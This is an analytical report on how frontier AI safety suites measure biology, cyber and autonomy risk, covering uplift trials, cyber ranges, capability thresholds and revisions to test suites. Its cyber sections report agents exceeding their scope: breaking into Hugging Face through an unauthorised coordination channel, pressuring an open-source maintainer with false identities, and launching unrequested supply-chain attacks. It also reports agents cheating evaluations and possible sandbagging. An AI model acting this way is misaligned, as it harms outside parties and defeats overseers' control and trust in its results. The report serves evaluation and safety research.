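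A second study in February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues), found much more uplift. It tested 57 novices on problems from eight sets of biology tasks, including the VCT, LAB-Bench and ABC-Bench. Ten participants from outside science and technology alternated between working with AI models and working with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task under one of the two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

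Zhang and colleagues report that AI models made the novices 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices scored 5.1 per cent on the VCT without models and 27.7 per cent with them, which is above the virologists' average.

The 4.16 figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a factor of about 3.5. Hong's 1.42 is a ratio of probabilities, so 3.5 is the fairer comparison.

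The age of the models can't explain the large difference that remains, because both groups of participants used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In Zhang's study, a novice could succeed by submitting the model's answer. Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them, so many participants would have done better by trusting the model more. Hong's participants, however, had to produce living cells and correctly assembled DNA, which no model could produce for them.

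Uplift also depends on how well people do without help. In Hong's trial, 55.3 per cent of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even a perfect assistant could have raised that rate at most 1.8-fold. By comparison, a group that scores 5 per cent on a written test could improve twentyfold. The internet group had eight weeks to search and try again, so they probably found much of what they would have learned from a model.

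One of Zhang's tasks supports this explanation. In a long virology problem, both groups received the published paper that described the method they needed, and the novices with models scored no better than those without (0.53 against 0.58). This result is not entirely reliable, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

Bad advice and poor technique are more likely explanations for the results of Hong's harder tasks. The high starting point can't explain them, because few people in either group succeeded and a good assistant had plenty of room to help.

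The two estimates are also closer than they look. With a starting accuracy of 5 per cent, the lower end of Zhang's interval corresponds to about a 2.4-fold gain, which is inside Hong's interval. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from such different studies. They recommend separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure.

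### From information to the whole path

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) explain more generally why test results and outcomes differ. They divide the path to a biological attack into six stages (ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion) and examine which tests provide evidence about each. Most tests cover ideation and parts of enhancement. There are no agreed tests for formulation or delivery, although failure at either stage could stop an attack.

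The evidence they collected falls into three layers:

| Layer | Main evidence | Results by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Long written questions about biological threats | Saturated |
| Practical knowledge and design | The VCT and a test of biological sequence design | Above most human experts, but not saturated |
| The whole path | Anthropic's uplift trials | Low, uncertain and uneven |

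The middle layer is becoming saturated. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored about 52 per cent on the VCT. The Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent, about the same as teams of leading virologists.

Results in the top layer changed little from model to model. Participants in Anthropic's trials wrote protocols that scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, both below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these changes may be noise. Opus 4.6 could also have recognised that it was being tested and performed below its ability. Because the trials score written protocols, they also leave out the physical work.

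A good indicator of biological danger would leave room for higher scores, have support from more than one company, and cover the whole path. Anterola and colleagues could not find one that meets all three conditions. The VCT meets the first two, and Anthropic's trials come closest to the third.

They argue that physical stages limit the danger even when a model gives excellent information. If an attacker has to pass every stage, the chance of completing the path can't be higher than the chance of passing the hardest one. That's true, but a gain at an easier stage can still matter. Suppose someone has a 20 per cent chance of planning correctly and a 1 per cent chance of getting through everything that follows. A model that raises the chance of planning correctly to 80 per cent raises the chance of completing the path from 0.2 to 0.8 per cent. Success is still unlikely, but four times as likely.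 Information from a model makes a difference unless people could already get it elsewhere.

The physical stages may also be weaker barriers than they seem. Anterola and colleagues point out that some stages have alternative routes. If each of two independent routes works one time in ten, a person who can try both has a 19 per cent chance of success. Laboratory automation could also let an AI model direct some work that is now done by hand.

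Anterola and colleagues suggest combining expert estimates of uplift at each stage to give companies a common minimum threshold. The threshold would count only gains at acquisition, formulation and delivery, so that saturated information tests couldn't trigger it. The fourfold gain in the example would not count if it came entirely from better planning. They acknowledge that nobody yet has the estimates the proposal needs. Sophisticated biological attacks have also been too rare to check such estimates against.

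### Specialised design tools

An attacker could also use specialised biological design tools, such as AI models trained on proteins or genomes. These can predict how changing a molecule will affect its properties. Tests of language models often leave these tools out.

*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that includes them. An AI agent has to propose single changes to proteins in 30 scenarios with a harmful goal. To avoid making anything dangerous, the researchers looked up the proposals among 187,695 existing laboratory measurements that the agent couldn't see. They found measurements for about 84 per cent of the final proposals and estimated the effects of the rest by computer.

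A score of zero means that a proposal is as risky as the average measured variant, and each point is one standard deviation. Fifteen recent models averaged 0.359 without tools and 0.475 with six tools and up to four rounds of revision, an increase of about a third. The share of their proposals in the riskiest tenth of measured variants rose only slightly, from 21.4 to 23.5 per cent. Random choice would put about 10 per cent there, so the models were well above chance even without tools.

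The tools may not account for all of the gain, because the models also had more chances to revise their work. Wang and colleagues gave the models extra rounds without tools to separate the two effects, but the results were too noisy to do so. They also set reasoning effort to low where they could, so a determined user might get better results.

*DRYLAB-Bench* covers a skill that the VCT and ABC-Bench omit, but high scores on it are far from showing that a model could help someone make a weapon. Chan and colleagues stress that improving a protein, producing a viable organism and giving that organism dangerous properties are separate achievements. Wang and colleagues describe their results as a severe latent threat to biosecurity, but a test of single protein changes can't establish that.

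AI agents may add most to the danger by letting people use specialised tools they couldn't operate alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) says agents can already do basic work selecting and running several such tools. Experts interviewed for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) thought better code generation had made the tools more accessible than in mid-2025, although model safeguards often blocked legitimate research too.

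Language model developers have little control over these tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 of the most advanced ones, which found that 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. A developer that tests its model alone could therefore miss an ability that the model gains when someone connects it to an open-source tool.

### Intent, materials and safeguards

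Even a perfect capability test would not measure the risk of an attack. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the harm from each success. Capability tests mainly provide evidence about the chance of success. Anterola and colleagues don't quantify either of the other two terms for biology.

The number of attempts depends on intent. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes the researcher David Manheim, who thinks the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. People who want to commit mass murder rarely have the expertise to make a biological weapon. An AI model that supplied the expertise could increase the number of people with both, but a trial with paid volunteers can't show how many people would use it. University of Cambridge research described in The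 Irish Times found that Boko Haram militants had used several AI models, including to design explosive devices.

Attackers also need materials and somewhere to work. Hong's participants had both, so the trial did not test whether a model could help someone obtain them. ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion task covers only part of this problem. Chan and colleagues note that the obstacles differ between attackers. For example, a group can pool its members' skills, and someone who already works in a laboratory has less need to get around outside controls.

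Two equally capable models can give users very different help if their safeguards differ. Anthropic's Fable model redirects most biology and chemistry requests to the older Opus 4.8, according to The Irish Times, so Fable's own test scores don't measure the help an ordinary customer gets. Hong's trial was run with the safety classifiers off, so it couldn't test them.

Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on, and they report that 89.6 per cent of the participants with AI models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This is troubling, but weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers analysed what participants had written, and someone who doesn't mention a safeguard may never have triggered it.

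*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, says there is "no agreed way to judge" whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. It calls for developers to report results on shared safeguard benchmarks, including how often the safeguards block harmless requests. They would report separately for each major way they offer a model, since vetted researchers may face fewer restrictions than the public. Current tests mostly examine the model's own protections and largely ignore access controls and the monitoring that might catch misuse after release.

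### Whether the suites overstate or understate the danger

Hong's trial supports the view that biology suites exaggerate the danger. By mid-2025, the best models outscored most virologists on the VCT, but in the trial they did not noticeably help novices complete the core laboratory tasks. Experts and forecasters had expected a large benefit. On this view, the suites measure knowledge rather than the ability to do laboratory work.

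The best reply is that the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, and that part of the problem may already be gone. If wrong advice held the novices back, models that make fewer mistakes could help them more. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Manual skill may also become less important. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory.

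Others think the suites understate the danger because they leave out newer models and better-equipped users. Someone with university training can ask more precise questions and is more likely to notice a wrong answer. Chan and colleagues describe CRISPR-GPT, a system that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. They also cite an analysis arguing that assessments like Hong's exaggerate the importance of hands-on skill.

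But the lack of a test for a combination of model and user is not evidence that the combination would have a large effect. Newer models' higher VCT scores are weak evidence of such an effect, because high scores on the same test did not lead to a clear benefit in 2025. Hong's novices also had advantages that few attackers would have, including a working laboratory and models without safety classifiers. A robotic laboratory helps only people who can get access to one, and its operators may check what they are doing.

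For an unaided novice using a mid-2025 model, the objection that suites overstate danger is better supported than the objection that they understate it. That support is much weaker for today's models. For a trained person with specialised tools, there is too little evidence to say how far the suites are wrong, or even in which direction. Developers therefore can't lower benchmark scores by a standard amount to account for the difficulty of laboratory work, because the right correction would depend on the user, the equipment and the stage of the work.

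New laboratory trials could narrow the uncertainty, particularly if they compared novices with people who have some training. More money is now available for such work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of the lab's job is to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.

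Even well-funded trials will struggle to keep up with model releases. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told The Irish Times that detecting a jump in biological capability would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Hong's participants finished in August 2025, and by the time the results came out the following February, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

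## What cyber and autonomy suites leave unmeasured

Cyber testers can get much closer to the real task than biology testers. They can build a company's computer network in software and tell a model to attack it. Until recently, though, most cyber tests were much smaller than that.

### From puzzles to simulated networks

The usual test is a capture-the-flag puzzle, a self-contained hacking challenge like those in Cybench. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI has 95 narrow tasks in four difficulty tiers. They cover skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute chose automated tests early on, partly because it often has little time with a new model before release.

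These tasks are nearly too easy to test the leading models. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the expert-level ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of them.

But each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, while a real attacker may have to link dozens of steps across many machines over days or weeks. To test this, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers, services and security flaws, arranged so that each break-in leads to the next.

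One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the attack's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so testers can also score incomplete attacks.

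Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, their totals would still differ by at least three about 37 per cent of the time. However, the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

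Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary office computers, so the result provided little evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

The results may also understate what the models can do, because their performance was still improving as they approached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

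### What a completed range shows

AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview results that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI described the same gaps in July 2026.

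A hypothetical example shows how much defenders could reduce a model's success rate. If they had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, and shut the attacker out as soon as they noticed one, an attack with no technical failures would finish unnoticed only about 19 per cent of the time. A model that finishes the undefended range in 30 per cent of attempts would then finish the defended one in about 6 per cent. If the chance of noticing each step were 1 per cent, the model would still succeed in about 22 per cent of attempts, and its result on the undefended range can't show which case is closer to reality.

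Defenders also make it harder to try again. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success on each of five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83 per cent of the time. But on a defended network, the first failure might lead the owners to fix the flaws or remove the attacker.

However, a model has no reason to avoid setting off alerts in a range where they have no consequences. It might set off far fewer if instructed to avoid them. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response to future ranges, which would let it test this directly.

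A range also always contains a route to the goal, because its designers put one there. A real company may have no complete chain of flaws, or it may have an easier route that nobody thought to simulate. Because the agent starts inside the network, its score doesn't measure whether it could have got in.

Epoch AI reports a different argument from sceptics who doubt that high scores mean great danger. They say GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But it doesn't show that the benchmarks mismeasured the model's skill, because users had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards and many potential targets have better defences than AISI's ranges.

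### How Astra reached the Critical level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attack if it meets either of two conditions. The first, described earlier, involves finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems. The second is devising and carrying out a new attack strategy from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal. Cyber ranges test something similar to the second condition, but the targets in AISI's ranges are not hardened.

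OpenAI's evidence for GPT-6 Astra mostly concerned the first condition. The table separates the shared benchmarks from OpenAI's own work and from tests by Irregular, an outside evaluator.

| Evidence | Source of the test | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Shared benchmark | 100% |
| ExploitGym | Shared benchmark | 42.4% |
| 20 recent flaws in the V8 engine | OpenAI | Found and used two unreported flaws |
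| Hardened browser and operating system | OpenAI, with experts | Escaped the browser's sandbox and took full control of the operating system |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | 63% on Easy, 30% on Medium, 39% on Hard, none on Elite |

The ExploitGym score comes from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary account of OpenAI's results. The same account lists 39 per cent on a version of ExploitBench dated June to August 2026, far below the 100 per cent on the original. The newer tasks may be harder, or Astra may have benefited from seeing the older flaws in training. Either way, OpenAI had good reason not to rely on the original score.

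The strongest evidence for the Critical rating came from tests that no other developer had run. These tests make the rating better supported but harder to compare with other developers' ratings. If a rival's model also scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the score would not show whether it was as dangerous as Astra. To find out, the rival would need its own set of recent flaws and its own experts, and it might set them easier or harder targets.

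FrontierCyber comes closer to a common test of the first condition. It uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of it. Astra did much better but left most Medium and Hard challenges unsolved. This suggests that Astra's success against one browser and one operating system is a poor guide to how it would do against other systems. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's rating, since a model could break into many hardened systems and still fail against others.

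The difficulty labels are also a poor guide. Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the challenges that are hard for human experts may not be the ones that are hard for models.

### Tests that reached real targets

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and had restricted the agents' access to the internet. METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

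According to the first disclosures, the models had looked for secret information to cheat the evaluation. Siddik (2026) treats these disclosures as preliminary in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*. METR judged that the models were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

OpenAI says Astra was not involved. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High and not Critical. Those ratings alone would have given little warning of the break-in. The break-in doesn't prove that a rating was wrong, because the ratings apply to individual models and hundreds of agents carried out the break-in.

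AISI had its own incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which it tested seven models on two cyber ranges, with the developers' cyber filters off and the internet deliberately available. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

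| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs in 43 is about 21 per cent, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left online.

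AISI's mistakes also contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to exceed its permitted scope to solve the task. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told them to keep away from real people because it had not expected this to be necessary.

### Actions nobody requested

The ranges did not measure what agents would do unasked, such as attacking a bystander. A model's tendency to do this belongs mainly in a test of conduct, and adding more puzzles to a cyber suite would not measure it.

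The AISI incident also points to an omission from the capability suite, because the agent tried to deceive people, while the steps in The Last Ones are attacks on computers. Attackers commonly combine the two, so a suite meant to cover cyber attack should test both. The attempt is only weak evidence that the agent is good at deception, since the maintainer saw through it.

Tests of conduct also have gaps. Astra appeared much better behaved than Sol in OpenAI's test with a tempting but illegitimate route, described earlier, but AISI reported the opposite order in September 2026. In AISI's simulations, Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other organisations rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra did this in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent.

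Both results could be right, because Astra may have learned to avoid one kind of temptation but not others. OpenAI added a similar warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, saying that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. This distorts results about conduct more than results about capability, because a model that completes a task must be capable of it.

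Whether a model takes actions nobody requested also affects which safeguards its developer needs. Checking customers' identities and refusing malicious requests can stop a human attacker, but not a model that starts an attack while working for an honest user. Preventing that requires limiting what the model can access and monitoring what it does.

### Many agents acting together

The number of agents more clearly belongs in the capability suite. An attacker with enough money can run hundreds of copies of a model, and a test of one copy may badly understate what they can do together.

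Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way into a system. In ten test runs, it would almost certainly find nothing. If 1,200 agents each tried independently, at least one would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. If that agent could tell the others, they could all use the same route.

Real agents may do better than this if they divide up the work, or worse if they all repeat the same mistake. Testers can find out only by running them together. If testers gave a group and a single agent the same total number of tokens, they could see whether cooperation helps or whether the group just has more computing power.

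Developers should choose how many agents to test together based on their threat model. A lone criminal may be able to afford to run ten, while a government or the developer itself could run thousands. Thresholds that refer to what "the model" can do don't specify this number, so two developers could test the same model in groups of different sizes and reach different conclusions.

A separate question about conduct is whether agents cooperate without being asked. At Hugging Face, agents did so through a channel they were not supposed to have. In AISI's runs, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. A suite that runs agents one at a time and erases everything between runs can't detect either behaviour.

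### The test environment

The third source of danger was the testing itself. No model score can cover this risk, because it also depends on the tester's network, permissions and monitoring. Siddik argues that the evaluation environment is part of the security boundary and should be examined too. Before a run, testers should list the agent's tools, credentials and routes to the outside, and check those routes. They should also decide who can stop the run and who must notify anyone affected.

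Four incidents at Anthropic all happened in cyber evaluations built by the same outside partner. Anthropic says Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet. Relying on one supplier lets its mistakes recur in many places, a risk that also applies to the biology tests several developers get from SecureBio.

The false instruction also makes the incidents harder to interpret. If an agent attacks a real company because it believes the company is fictional, testers learn that it can carry out the attack, but they learn less about whether it would knowingly harm anyone. AISI has the same difficulty with its own runs, since it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

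A poorly secured test environment can also distort capability scores. An agent that can reach the answers or the scoring program may get full marks without solving the task. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Scores gained by cheating overstate the model's ability at the intended task, although cheating may itself take considerable skill.

AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, measures one part of the containment problem by testing whether agents can break out of a closed environment. The results could help testers decide how strong the environment for their other tests has to be. But the benchmark would not have prevented AISI's own incident, because the agents there used internet access that AISI had given them and none tried to escape.

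AISI has since begun adding finer network controls and live monitoring to its ranges. Cutting off the internet entirely would be safer, but it would remove tools and information that a real attacker would have, so the scores might understate the danger.

### Measuring AI research from inside

Tests of autonomy also rely on simplified versions of the activities they are meant to assess. AISI groups its autonomy tasks into precursor skills, simplified AI research and simplified self-replication. The best models now complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. Such tasks are much shorter than a research project, which also requires people to choose the question and recognise when an approach has failed.

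For automated AI research, the developer's threshold usually concerns how much faster its own research goes. A public benchmark can't show this, since it doesn't include the company's code, computing equipment or staff. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, recommend using benchmarks such as RE-Bench alongside evidence from inside the company, including:

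- the share of software tasks in the company's own codebase that the model can complete;
- how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI models and how much to those designed by people;
- spending on running models for research, compared with researchers' salaries;
- how quickly the company reduces the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance;
- comparisons of people, models and mixed teams on matched research tasks;
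- surveys of how much the model speeds up employees' work.

These measures are more direct than benchmark scores, and they don't reach a ceiling when a model has solved every question. Developers need such evidence because models are reaching the top scores on existing tests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". A company then has to rely more on usage figures and its own researchers' judgement, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.7.

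Companies' figures are hard to compare, even when they appear to measure the same thing. Suppose a company has 900 small fixes that take an hour each and 100 projects that take 40 hours each, and its model can do all the fixes but none of the projects. The model completes 90 per cent of the work measured by number of tasks, but only 18 per cent measured by hours. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to count and weight such tasks, or how much human review a task can involve before it no longer counts as the model's work.

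Employee surveys have similar problems. If a model makes coding ten times faster, and coding takes up half of a project's time, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. An employee could truthfully report either number, depending on the question. Employees may also overestimate the benefit of a tool they enjoy, or one their employer makes.

Common definitions would help, and Delaney and colleagues want industry bodies or regulators to issue standard reporting templates. Even with these, each company would still measure the model in its own codebase, with its own staff. A rise in one company's figures from quarter to quarter may be meaningful if the company keeps its method fixed, but a difference between two companies may only reflect how they organise their work.

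Outsiders also have to trust data they can't reproduce. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies publish the strongest arguments against their own conclusions, explain any omitted evidence and describe their methods in a technical annex. These are good rules, but a company can follow them and still choose the measures that suit it.

Internal use can also reveal problems that a short test misses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting agents based on the model work more widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. The institute therefore wants developers to rely more on gradual deployment and live monitoring. But this evidence arrives after the model has started work, so monitoring can limit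 the damage from a dangerous model but can't replace a decision about whether to start using it.

### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers want to study a few long, realistic tasks in depth. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call this approach open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (May 2026). The tasks would take a person days or weeks and usually involve real services or users. Testers can help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are studying, and they read its records closely instead of reducing the result to a score.

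Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. If a task is specified precisely enough to mark automatically, developers can also train for it, so a model may get better at the test without getting better at real work. A capable agent may also fail a benchmark because it meets a login check or runs out of budget. Policymakers who want early warning need to know the most an agent can do under good conditions, but testers can't feasibly provide those conditions for hundreds of tasks.

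In the first trial, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The trial was meant to test programming less than the ability to handle accounts, forms, a privacy policy and Apple's review. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent had lost track of credentials it already had.

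The records contained details that a passing result alone would have left out. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. It also cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3 without being told to. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing, which Apple's reviewers either missed or accepted.

The main objection is that nobody can standardise this kind of evaluation. Another team might give the agent more help, Apple might change its rules, and a later agent might find a published account of the earlier attempt online. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such studies can't cleanly rank models, because results may vary more between runs of one model than between two different models. They think the trade-off is worthwhile, since standardisation is part of the reason benchmarks differ from real work.

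The seriousness of the objection depends on what a developer wants to show. One well-documented success in an open-world evaluation can establish that a model is able to do something dangerous, even if it would usually fail. OpenAI's expert-led work on Astra was useful for the same reason. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because another team, or the same team with a larger budget, might have succeeded. Open-world evaluations also can't replace a shared suite for comparing developers.

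Competitors could still use the same procedure. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that testers state exactly which ability they are studying, do practice runs first, monitor the agent live, record every human intervention, and publish the agent's records and costs. Two companies that followed these rules would not get comparable scores, but outsiders could see how each had reached its conclusion. If the test involved a cyber attack, the companies would probably have to withhold some of the records to avoid helping attackers.

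Three UK AISI staff co-wrote the paper, and two months later UK AISI had no live monitoring on the evaluation that went wrong. In the app trial, Apple required a person to approve the public release. A cyber evaluation on the open internet has no such check unless the testers build one, and the people whose systems an agent might attack have not agreed to take part.

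## How suites and pass marks are revised

When testers find a gap in a suite, or models start getting nearly full marks on it, someone has to change it. They can correct faulty questions, add harder ones, retire a test, or move the pass mark or the threshold it is based on. Only moving the pass mark or threshold changes what the developer has promised, but any of these revisions can change which models count as dangerous.

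Even a small correction to a test's answer key can change whether a model passes. Suppose a virology test has 100 questions and a pass mark of 80 per cent, and the answer key is wrong for six questions. A model that answers 82 questions correctly, including those six, scores only 76. Once testers fix the key, it scores 82 and passes, although neither the model nor the pass mark has changed.

### Carrying a pass mark over to a new version

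Adding harder questions can shift scores much further. Suppose a developer treats a score of 80 per cent or more on version 1 of a test as a sign of danger. A model scores 90 per cent, so the developer adds safeguards. Testers then write version 2, which keeps 50 typical questions from version 1 and adds 50 harder ones.

| | Old questions | New questions | Version 2 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's model | 90% | 40% | 65% |
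| A model exactly at the old pass mark | 80% | 20% | 50% |

A pass mark of 50 per cent on version 2 is therefore equivalent to the old mark of 80. If the developer kept the mark at 80, the standard would become much weaker, and a model that needed safeguards under version 1 would appear safe under version 2.

Testers rarely have a model that scores exactly at the old pass mark, so they estimate the new one from models on either side. Suppose a weaker model gets 70 per cent of the old questions and 10 per cent of the new ones, which is 40 per cent overall. A straight line between this model and the developer's model puts the new pass mark at 52.5 per cent. That is slightly too high, because scores on the harder questions don't rise in a straight line, and a model that scored 51 per cent would wrongly fall below the mark. Testing more models near the mark reduces the error.

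Matching scores between versions of a suite is called linking. Questions that appear in both versions are especially useful when testers can no longer run the older models. If today's models get more of these questions right than earlier models did, today's models are probably more capable, and testers can allow for this when they estimate how hard the new questions are.

The link becomes unreliable if the shared questions have leaked into training data. A model might get 80 per cent of them right, partly from memory, but only 8 per cent of the new ones. If testers wrongly assumed that this model was at the old pass mark, they would set the new mark at 44 per cent instead of 50. This error is on the side of caution in a test for danger, because more models will reach the lower mark. The shared questions are also useless for linking if every recent model gets all of them right, or if there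 are too few. A score of 80 per cent has a standard error of nearly 6 points with 50 shared questions, and about 9 with 20.

Linking works worst when a revision adds questions on a skill that version 1 left out, such as large-scale production. Two models that both answer 80 per cent of the old questions correctly might answer 10 and 40 per cent of the new ones correctly. If the old and new questions count equally, their totals are 45 and 60 per cent. No single score on version 2 then matches the old pass mark, so the developer has to go back to the threshold and decide which combinations of skills would be dangerous.

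Linking also can't show how large a difference in capability a gap in scores represents. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has an interval scale, on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement. A developer that sets a warning level 10 points below its pass mark can't assume that a 10-point gap will give it as much warning on the next version.

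### METR's time-horizon suite

METR's suite of software tasks has gone through several of these changes in public. METR measures the difficulty of each task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Nobody has to add safeguards when a model reaches a particular horizon, but METR has tried to use the measure to help judge whether a model had crossed one of OpenAI's thresholds.

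METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed another 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The removed or changed tasks generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. METR then retested 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier, so readers could compare the two versions directly.

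| Model | Horizon on the old suite (minutes) | Horizon on version 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

GPT-5 would have been below a hypothetical three-hour pass mark on the old suite and above it on the new one. Older models' horizons fell on the new suite while newer models' rose, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

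METR also switched testing software, and it checked the effect by running five models on the old tasks with both programs. With the new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. When METR compared scores task by task, o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher with the old software. But METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to chance.

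In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its analysis without changing any tasks. METR predicts a model's chance of success with the curve 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Its calculation had penalised steep curves, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A model previously measured at 10 hours could therefore drop to 8, below a pass mark of 9.

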